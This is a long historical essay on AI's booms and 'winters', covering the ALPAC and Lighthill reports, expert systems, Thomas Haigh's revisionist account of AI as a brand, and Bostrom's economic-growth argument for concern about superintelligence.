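The best record of what happened comes from the notebooks of one participant, Ray Solomonoff. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* uses them to list 20 people who came at some point. Between three and about eight attended on a typical day, and only Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all eight weeks. McCarthy hoped for a joint project and asked whether the others were interested in chess, but most preferred their own ideas. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the department's dictionary. In AI the word came to mean a rule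 of thumb that shortens a search.

Early AI researchers had already met the problem that would trouble the field for decades, which is that the time a search takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that kept changing its own connections until it settled into a stable state. The time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. John McCarthy thought speeding up search was the only real problem.

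### Early programs and military money

Some participants already had programs to discuss. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems in mathematical logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that played draughts, though he was mainly interested in how a machine could learn the game.

The US military soon became the main funder of American AI research through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the Department of Defense set up after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that Simon and Newell's bold predictions helped win ARPA's support. Most of the research took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

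The most admired program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and answered typed questions about them, such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. Many researchers hoped the same techniques would work beyond the simulated table, but they did not, and Winograd later said he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

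### The ALPAC report

The first official verdict against a branch of AI concerned machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated simple Russian sentences, including one saying that the quality of crude oil depends on its calorie content. In 1964 the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for an Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess what their funding had achieved since then.

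ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints four machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea piglets", as "maritime piglets". Another gave both "onion" and "bow" for something the experimenters had sent up. In a test on physics texts, people who read raw machine output understood 29 percent less than those who read a human translation, and took 21 percent longer. Using the Georgetown system and having editors correct its output took longer and cost more than hiring a translator. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no request on hand for a full-time translator.

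ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon. But it supported further research on computers and language. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on this research as a science, not as a way to get cheaper translations.

Funders remembered ALPAC's verdict better than its proposal. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, thought the committee might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but adds that people exaggerate its effect. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had stopped before it appeared, and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Hutchins also thinks ALPAC unfairly compared general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental,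 with the 1954 demonstration, whose builders had designed it around a small set of sentences. That criticism of the method is fair, but it does little to show that the translations were good.

### What Lighthill argued

In Britain, the setback came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council, which paid for most British university research, was getting more and more applications from AI researchers and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and his survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

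Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Category B was "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. He counted as a robot anything that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, including SHRDLU. He judged this category a failure, and with it the idea that AI was a single field.

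Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step of a plan, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Programmers avoided the explosion by supplying detailed human knowledge of one problem. Chess programs, for example, relied on people's judgement of what makes a good position, but still played only as well as a good club amateur. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever. Scientists wrote to him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he was unimpressed because similar predictions had failed.

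The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, with its own clear aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* makes the same complaint, that Lighthill had left no room for studying problem-solving independently of its applications and of the brain. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used ordinary engineering and no AI. McCarthy answered that the system depended on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would be a different problem. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although he admitted that some had briefly been over-optimistic about getting round it. Ashby's talk at Dartmouth confirms that the problem was known then.

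McCarthy and Sutherland made the stronger argument about categories, since a science can study problem-solving for its own sake. Their view of the field's results was fairly close to Lighthill's. McCarthy called AI research "only moderately successful". Lighthill also predicted that the field would break up over the next 25 years, as each part joined the subject it applied to. He was largely right up to the end of the century, and he declined to look beyond that.

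### The supposed winter of 1974–1980

According to an overview published with a later copy of the Lighthill report, British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next big British programme grew out of a meeting in 1982.

In the United States, ARPA began cutting its support in the early 1970s. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts worth $2 million a year shrinking "to almost nothing". Moravec blamed escalating promises. Researchers had delivered much less than they first proposed, felt they couldn't promise less the next time, and so promised more.

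The usual history combines these events into one winter, but they were only loosely connected. ALPAC reported eight years before 1974 and dealt only with translation, Lighthill advised a British council, and ARPA had grievances against its own contractors. A general decline is also disputed. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that the research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s and that the first winter never happened.

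### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who worked at Stanford, drew much the same lesson as Lighthill, that programs succeed when they contain a great deal of knowledge about one subject, and he based a method on it. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's reasoning as rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what was wrong. Feigenbaum's group built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, so that other people could add rules about other subjects.

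XCON was the example that convinced businesses. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many configurations, and staff had to check that the parts in each order would work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon put their knowledge into 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Government funding followed, mostly because of fear of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum warned of a threat from Japan because AI researchers, having broken their promises in the 1960s, could no longer raise money by making new ones. The threat was largely imaginary, because the Japanese planned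 basic research and no commercial products.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with about $1 billion to spend over a decade. The Europeans put $1.5 billion into a five-year programme called ESPRIT, and the British spent $500 million on one called Alvey. DARPA assumed that the existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster hardware. The initiative's test case was a self-driving vehicle.

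### Where "AI winter" comes from

The phrase became known through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, an event that by then resembled a trade fair. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the panel's transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott behind XCON) asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years ahead. DARPA's vehicles would not drive, the Japanese project would achieve nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI.

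McDermott said that "some" called this condition the AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter, so he did not claim to have coined the term. He did not think even a milder version was very likely, but he wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people for them, and he expected the results to disappoint. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to senior people at the Pentagon, and that big business largely determined what was in fashion with the government. An official had told him that ARPA had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park entirely for expert-system companies. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought the people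 running the government's programmes were level-headed, and expected the funding to continue.

### The collapse after 1987

At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle and moved its computing research towards fast numerical machines. Work on speech recognition had gone well, but most of Strategic Computing had not, and the agency's budget was under pressure.

The market for expert systems collapsed at about the same time, and historians give two explanations. IEEE Spectrum says the systems needed specialised hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Communications of the ACM puts more weight on upkeep, because companies that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

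The hardware explanation accounts for the failure of firms that made special AI workstations, but expert-system software could have moved to ordinary computers, so upkeep probably mattered more. DEC could afford the upkeep, which would have been about $6 million a year if each of the 59 people cost $100,000, well below the savings it reported. But few companies had a problem as expensive as DEC's. Investors' fatigue with ambitious software does not fully explain the decline, since database software came out of universities and start-ups at about the same time and made companies such as Oracle very rich.

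### The revival from 2012

The next boom came from neural networks, which the leading textbooks of the expert-system years had dismissed. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook had two sentences on them, and Patrick Winston's left them out. A few researchers carried on, including Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, who trained networks with back-propagation. This method works backwards from an error in the answer to find how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. In the 1990s, researchers still lacked the data and computing power to use the approach for most purposes.

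The web later supplied the data, and chips designed for video games supplied the computing power. AlexNet, a network with 650,000 artificial neurons, won the 2012 image-recognition contest, in which entrants had to sort more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories. The next year, almost every competitor used a neural network. By 2017 many had error rates of about 5 percent, a third of AlexNet's, and the organisers ended the contest.

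The technology that revived AI was therefore different from the one that had failed in 1987. Anyone who treats the present boom as a third round of the same cycle has to assume that the cycle comes from how people make promises and fund research, whatever the method.

### Six ways to divide the history

Writers who agree on most of these events group them differently. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, arranged *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) mainly by research topic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition, 2020), with a short history under dated headings. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote a popular history, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020). Garvey borrows the idea of three booms from the Japanese researcher Yutaka Matsuo. In 2017 John Launchbury, then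 an office director at DARPA, described AI as three waves.

| Account | Main periods | What marks a period |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Early explorations, 1950s–60s; "efflorescence", mid-1960s to mid-1970s; applications, 1970s to early 1980s; large national projects; new methods from the 1980s | Research topics and methods |
| Russell and Norvig | Early enthusiasm, 1952–69; "a dose of reality", 1966–73; expert systems, 1969–86; neural networks return, from 1986; probability and machine learning, from 1987; big data, from 2001; deep learning, from 2011 | Mood at first, then method |
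| Wooldridge | Golden age, 1956–74; winter, early 1970s to early 1980s; expert systems, to the late 1980s; later work on robots, agents and deep learning | Funding and mood, then method |
| Garvey, after Matsuo | Boom from the 1950s, bust by the early 1970s; boom in the early 1980s, bust by the end of the decade; third boom now | Promises, and the money they attract |
| Communications of the ACM | Steady growth to the end of the 1970s; bubble in the 1980s; one winter of about two decades; revival in the 2010s | Public attention, funding and size of the field |
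| DARPA | Handcrafted knowledge; statistical learning; "contextual adaptation", mostly still to come | Method |

The decade Nilsson describes as a flowering of AI includes the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, which other writers use to explain a winter. DARPA's funding cuts did more than anything else to create the idea of AI winters, but its own division of AI's history into periods has no winters. Periods based on method can also overlap. Russell and Norvig date expert systems from 1969, so in their history the method behind the second boom was growing throughout the first winter. A history based on funding can't easily show this overlap, because total funding is either rising or falling.

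### The 1990s by three different measures

The 1990s were a bad decade for AI in terms of money and attention. DARPA had turned to other kinds of computing, and the expert-system companies were disappearing. Communications of the ACM gives no funding totals, but it tracks how often English-language books mention artificial intelligence. The rate fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 it was less than a third of its peak. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to two AI researchers in 1994 and then to none until after 2010.

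The same decade was productive in method, with early successes for learning from data, the approach that now dominates AI. According to IEEE Spectrum, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio used neural networks at Bell Laboratories to read characters, and American banks adopted the technique to process cheques. At IBM, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. Another IBM group, led by Peter Brown, returned to machine translation, which ALPAC had considered so unpromising. The group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how likely each word was to translate another, rather than writing rules of grammar.

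A third answer is based on the size of the field. In 1991 the two main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though for only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter may have been partly an American and British one.

Much of the work on learning escaped notice because researchers called it machine learning or pattern recognition. McDermott's worst case had included researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. A count of how often books use the words "artificial intelligence" doesn't show whether researchers renamed a project or abandoned it.

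## Historians who dispute the usual history

Thomas Haigh, who wrote the columns in Communications of the ACM that deny the first AI winter, is a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and studied AI as a student in the early 1990s. He thinks AI research grew throughout the supposed winter of 1974–1980. In his view, the real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades, rather than the six years popular accounts give it. He also argues that "artificial intelligence" works like a brand that researchers and companies have attached to a series of loosely related techniques. He is writing a book on this theme, *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, which MIT Press plans to publish in 2027.

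### Growth during the supposed first winter

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh looked for signs that the AI community shrank in the 1970s. He found two sources of data, and neither showed a decline.

SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, the year Lighthill's report appeared. That was about twice as many as in 1969. Membership then nearly tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what are usually considered the worst years of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

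The other source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. The only pause came during what most histories call a golden age.

These figures make it hard to believe that people lost interest in AI in the 1970s, but they don't measure grants. Students could join SIGART for its bulletin even while laboratories were losing their main contracts. Printed mentions are even weaker evidence, because criticism of AI raises the count as much as promotion does, and Haigh notes that several books attacking the field's promises had appeared.

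The ACM may also be the wrong comparison. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to a later column by Haigh. That is growth of about 20 percent a year, and SIGART grew only slightly faster. The comparison is rough, since the degree figures count only new graduates and membership counts everyone. But SIGART's growth is about what we would expect if a fairly constant share of computer science students took an interest in AI. Even if interest in AI only kept pace with the rapid growth of computer science, that doesn't look much like an AI winter.

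### Why the leading laboratories remembered a winter

Haigh accepts that some laboratories lost money. In the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. The agency supported well-connected groups without formal competition and did not ask them for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of ARPA money, went back there to run an ARPA-funded project, and later served a second term at ARPA.

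This ended after Congress, worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities, barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military purpose. The rule applied to every subject, so a laboratory could lose money even if its sponsors still believed in AI. But in *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the first column in the series, Haigh wrote that broken promises had made government funders reluctant to keep supporting some of the best-known AI projects by the early 1970s. The robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was one of those that lost ARPA funding, and Peter Hart, who had worked on it, moved into expert systems.

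The people who lost this money were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. The main international AI conference in 1977 had nearly 1,000 registrants, and six of its nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. Seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and Haigh found that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Students elsewhere probably learned what had happened to AI from someone connected with the laboratories that suffered most.

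Haigh has called their experience a "frost", according to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of a podcast interview with him. He said in the interview that the people who discussed a possible AI winter in the mid-1980s did not mention an earlier one, and that MIT insiders applied the label to the 1970s only in the 1990s. Online summaries then spread the label, and by 2014 Wikipedia's article *AI winter* listed 1974–80 and 1987–93 as the two major winters. A label applied later can still be accurate, as the name "First World War" is.

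Both sides could be right if they are measuring different things. Suppose three large laboratories had $3 million a year each and 30 other universities had $50,000 each, for a total of $10.5 million. If the large laboratories lost half their money while the number of other universities doubled, the total would fall to $7.5 million, although almost twice as many places would be doing AI research. Haigh has shown that the number of people interested in AI rose, but not what happened to total funding. Because ARPA had provided so much of that funding, a fall is quite possible.

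### The Lighthill affair in the archives

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concluded that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on what to find. The usual history presents Lighthill as an independent outsider whose verdict turned funders against AI. Agar examined Lighthill's papers and those of Donald Michie, who ran Britain's best-known AI laboratory, at Edinburgh.

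Agar also traced Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. This belief made him unlikely to admire a robot that had no practical use. Lighthill's paper on the noise made by moving air founded a new branch of acoustics, but he had held it back for sixteen months in the early 1950s to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines.

Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. The council could have steered Lighthill while still wanting an honest assessment. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) accepts that the steer was quite strong but leaves open how much it influenced him. Lighthill's report lists about fifty people he consulted, including McCarthy, Minsky and I. J. Good. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham wrote that he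 basically agreed with the conclusions. Michie complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty, and had not asked enough AI experts.

Michie himself may have supplied the framework for Lighthill's attack. In an earlier survey for the same council, he had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the study of the brain at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. The drawing so closely matches Lighthill's three categories that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken them from it, directly or indirectly.

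The consequences at Edinburgh are also less clear than the usual history implies. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He had an obvious interest in saying so. But in the same year Needham and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the centre had survived but was short of both.

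The strength of Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion doesn't depend on who asked for the report. But if the council already wanted a particular answer about one difficult laboratory, the report is poor evidence that funders in general had looked at AI and lost faith in it. Haigh also considers it unclear whether the report caused an international collapse.

### A slump of two decades

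Haigh proposes a different AI winter, which began when the market for expert systems collapsed. *Between the Booms* (2024) reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, and graduate students and young researchers had fewer opportunities. Haigh also cites the long decline in printed mentions of AI and the absence of Turing Awards for AI work from 1995 to 2010.

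The gap in Turing Awards is the weakest of these. Haigh himself says that major awards come years after the research they honour. There was also an earlier, longer gap between Newell and Simon's award in 1975 and the next one for AI in 1994. Those nineteen years included the second half of the 1970s, when Haigh thinks the field was growing, and the whole expert-systems boom, so a gap in awards isn't much evidence of a slump. The awards that ended the later gap also honoured work done during the supposed winter. Judea Pearl won in 2011 for methods of probabilistic reasoning that he had published in a 1988 book, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won in 2018 for neural network research they had continued through the 1990s and 2000s.

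Printed mentions don't capture work done under other names, in products as well as research. In the 1980s, companies used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complicated process with rules. In the 1990s, they sold much the same idea as "business logic".

Conference attendance is better evidence because it counts people, but the total depends on which conferences are included. Two general meetings dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robots and computer vision. One of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and eventually became much larger than the main American AI meeting. Leaving its early years out of the total would make the slump look deeper than it was.

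AI does seem to have lost money and prestige after 1987, judging by conference attendance, grants and the fate of the start-ups. But Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established AI staff moved to other fields in large numbers. He also thinks the research became more interesting once fewer people were paying attention. At MIT, Rodney Brooks argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings, as insects do, instead of planning every movement from an internal model of the world. By the early 2000s, a company Brooks founded with his students had put millions of robot vacuum cleaners in homes.

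### How Dartmouth became the birthplace of AI

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop appears in almost every history of AI, but the research it discussed was not new. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, calls Dartmouth the field's official "birthplace" (the quotation marks are Kline's) and uses unpublished archives to examine the workshop's complicated relationship with two existing fields. Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and automata studies dealt with abstract models of computing machines.

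Haigh points out that McCarthy and Shannon were already editing a collection of papers on automata that covered much of the same ground as the workshop, and that people in cybernetics were already working on neural networks. Popular books had even claimed that machines could think. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949) described every computer as a thinking machine and told readers how to build a simple one from light bulbs and relays.

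McCarthy added the name "artificial intelligence." He later explained that he had wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. Haigh quotes this explanation in the talk *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* as an example of what a brand does, since owners originally branded cattle to show whose they were.

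Historians could have dated the start of AI to another meeting, such as a 1958 British symposium on the "Mechanization of Thought Processes". They probably settled on Dartmouth because four of its participants, Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, went on to found the three leading American AI laboratories and were among the eleven people who won the Turing Award in its first ten years. These four also favoured symbolic AI, so a history that begins with them tends to treat neural networks as a side branch. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I*, argues that the early builders of neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and emotion, and that they don't fit the standard picture of computing as a project of calculation and control.

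### One name for many techniques

Haigh calls AI a brand, though not as an insult. A brand can cover products that have little in common, and it can outlive all of them. Netflix, for example, kept its name when it moved from posting DVDs to streaming films. Haigh thinks "AI" has worked the same way. The name made a small project look like a step towards a thinking machine, which helped researchers raise money. Whether a project was called AI often depended on who was doing the work.

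One of his examples is route-finding. In 1968 the SRI team published A*, a method for finding the shortest path between two points, which it needed for its robot Shakey. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with AI, had already invented a closely related method for the same job, but only A* became part of the history of AI.

Speech recognition is a larger example of the same thing. ARPA paid for research on it in the 1970s as part of AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM worked on the same problem but did not think of its work as AI. Most AI researchers expected a program to need a great deal of knowledge about language and the world. Jelinek's group instead used a large collection of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, and used these estimates to guess what a speaker had said. The largest part of the collection was 100 million words of legal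 documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Today's chatbots also produce text by choosing likely next words, so one of their predecessors was developed outside AI.

Work on neural networks stopped being called AI, then later became the main thing the term refers to. Neural networks were in the Dartmouth proposal, but in the 1970s and 1980s researchers cited them much less often than symbolic work. Many of the people who studied them worked in psychology or electrical engineering departments and used other names for their research. As late as 2011, when Michael Wooldridge invited machine-learning specialists to help choose papers for the main European AI conference, few were interested. Within about ten years the same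 community was calling its work AI. According to the Free University of Brussels (VUB, 2026), *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), by Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, treats this kind of disappearance and return as normal. The book presents the field as a network of ideas that mutate, combine and sometimes fade from view.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh attributes the return of the term "artificial intelligence" to its place in popular culture. Most people know it from films, whereas "machine learning" sounds technical. He thinks this helps those who warn of catastrophe, because listeners would ask how large language models could kill everyone, but everyone has seen a Terminator film and can already picture artificial intelligence doing it. This may well explain why some people find the warning easy to believe, but it doesn't show that the warning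 is wrong. People can ask how it would happen whichever term is used, and judge the answer.

The linguist Emily Bender goes further, arguing in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says that the systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and match photographs of faces are separate and that people built them for separate purposes, but their shared label suggests a single flexible machine that can do everything.

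That is true of AlphaFold and Stockfish but much less true of the leading language models, since one model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. Haigh's version has a similar difficulty. A UWM announcement of one of his talks claims that none of the technologies called AI has come close to delivering human-like intelligence. That is hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026 without adding that the systems' abilities are still uneven.

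A field can change its methods without becoming a mere brand. Medicine has replaced bloodletting with antibiotics, and we still think of it as one subject because its practitioners still have the same aim. Haigh partly accepts this. In his *AI History Project*, he describes AI from the 1960s to the 1980s as an established part of computer science, with its own courses, journals and laboratory exercises. Throughout that time, he says, people kept predicting a revolution in ten years.

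It is also possible to accept one part of the revision without the other. Bender agrees with Haigh about the label but repeats the usual account of the winters, in which the ALPAC and Lighthill reports led to large cuts. And if Haigh is right that "AI" is a brand, then counts of how often the words appear in print measure the brand's popularity, which weakens his evidence for both the growth in the 1970s and the later slump.

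### What happened outside Britain and America

Haigh points out that English-language histories of AI treat it as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. AI funding in South Korea was rising during the years that an American historian calls a winter, so a South Korean historian might reasonably call them a boom.

This criticism applies to Haigh's work too. SIGART belonged to an American society, and his word counts come from texts in English. Historians would need the same figures for Japan, France, the Soviet Union and other countries before they could call the slump a worldwide winter.

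### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be total yearly spending on AI from about 1965 to 2010, adjusted for inflation and broken down by country and laboratory. The usual history would be right about money if the total fell steeply around 1974 and stayed low until 1980, while Haigh would be right if other agencies and universities made up for what MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost.

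Whoever compiled the total would have to classify projects by what the researchers did, because so many projects changed names. Jelinek's work at IBM would count in every year, and so would neural network research in psychology departments. This would mean reading old grant applications, which is much slower than searching for a phrase.

Haigh suspects that student enrolments, researcher numbers and publications all grew steadily through the 1970s and 1980s, and he describes his two sources as only a first step towards checking this. Assessing careers would require separate figures on how many people with new doctorates in AI found jobs in the field each year, since a subject can enrol more students while offering them fewer posts.

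Grants and careers do not measure technical progress. The best evidence of it would come from performance on tasks that stayed the same for decades, such as the playing strength of chess programs or the share of words that speech recognisers get wrong. If performance improved about as fast during the AI winters as in the good years, the winters affected AI's funding and reputation but had little effect on what machines could do.

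## The case for concern from long-run growth and past neglect

People can accept the usual history of booms and winters and still find a warning in it. Bostrom does so in the first chapter of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, which makes five main claims about the past and what it implies:

1. Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it could happen again.
2. Forecasters have been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1940s, but this doesn't show that it is impossible or far off.
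3. Early AI projects failed for particular technical reasons, and later methods overcame some of them.
4. Machines that reach the human level will probably pass it soon afterwards.
5. The founders of the field expected human-level machines but hardly considered what would come next, or whether it might be dangerous.

Bostrom argues, partly from surveys of experts, that human-level AI has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century and that the results could be as bad as human extinction. He draws the modest conclusion that the topic is "worth a closer look".

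### Three growth modes

Bostrom first compares how long the world economy took in different eras to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. In early prehistory this took about a million years. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes.

Even at a constant growth rate, a larger economy adds a fixed amount of output faster, so doubling times are a better comparison. Bostrom takes his doubling times from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three "growth modes", each with its own roughly constant growth rate.

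| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a fourth growth mode brought a similar speed-up, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would fall to 2.3 weeks (dividing by 144) or 1.3 weeks (dividing by 246). An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and end the year 67 million times larger. Physical limits would presumably stop this growth well before then.

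Bostrom uses the pattern of past growth to weaken the assumption that the future must resemble the recent past, since people in earlier ages might have found it just as absurd that the economy would one day double several times in a single lifetime. He doesn't offer the pattern as a forecast. He says he places little weight on it and has stronger reasons for taking machine intelligence seriously.

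He also suggests that an economy could hardly double in weeks without minds much faster than ours. If so, such growth would require something like advanced AI, but this is a reason to expect AI only if we have some other reason to expect the growth.

### Objections to the growth argument

Two speed-ups are very few to generalise from, and the two-week estimate depends on which curve Hanson used. He also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

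The industrial figure is partly an extrapolation too. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, a difference he explained by saying that the industrial mode had not fully taken over. Using 15 years instead gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. That would still be astonishing, but the exact number is clearly unreliable. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

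The ancient figures are also doubtful. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He was mainly criticizing a rival to Hanson's model, one in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, but both models rely on estimates of how fast ancient economies grew.

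The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, showed how much a conclusion about past growth can depend on one bad estimate. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the economy only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives roughly a hundredfold increase, which is plausible without any speeding up. An error in the population estimate for the year 0 could account for most of that difference.

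The recent speed-up in growth is much more certain than the earlier one, which rests on poor ancient data. Karnofsky (2021), in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, considers it undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before.

There is no agreed explanation for either. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* adds that a good explanation would have to account for the times when growth did not jump. Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. Before it, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed that limit. If this is right, another jump would require removing another limit of similar importance.

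### Why growth might speed up again

Economists have proposed a mechanism for accelerating growth that doesn't depend on coal. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates it with an economy that uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up because a richer economy can pay for more invention, and everyone can use an invention at once.

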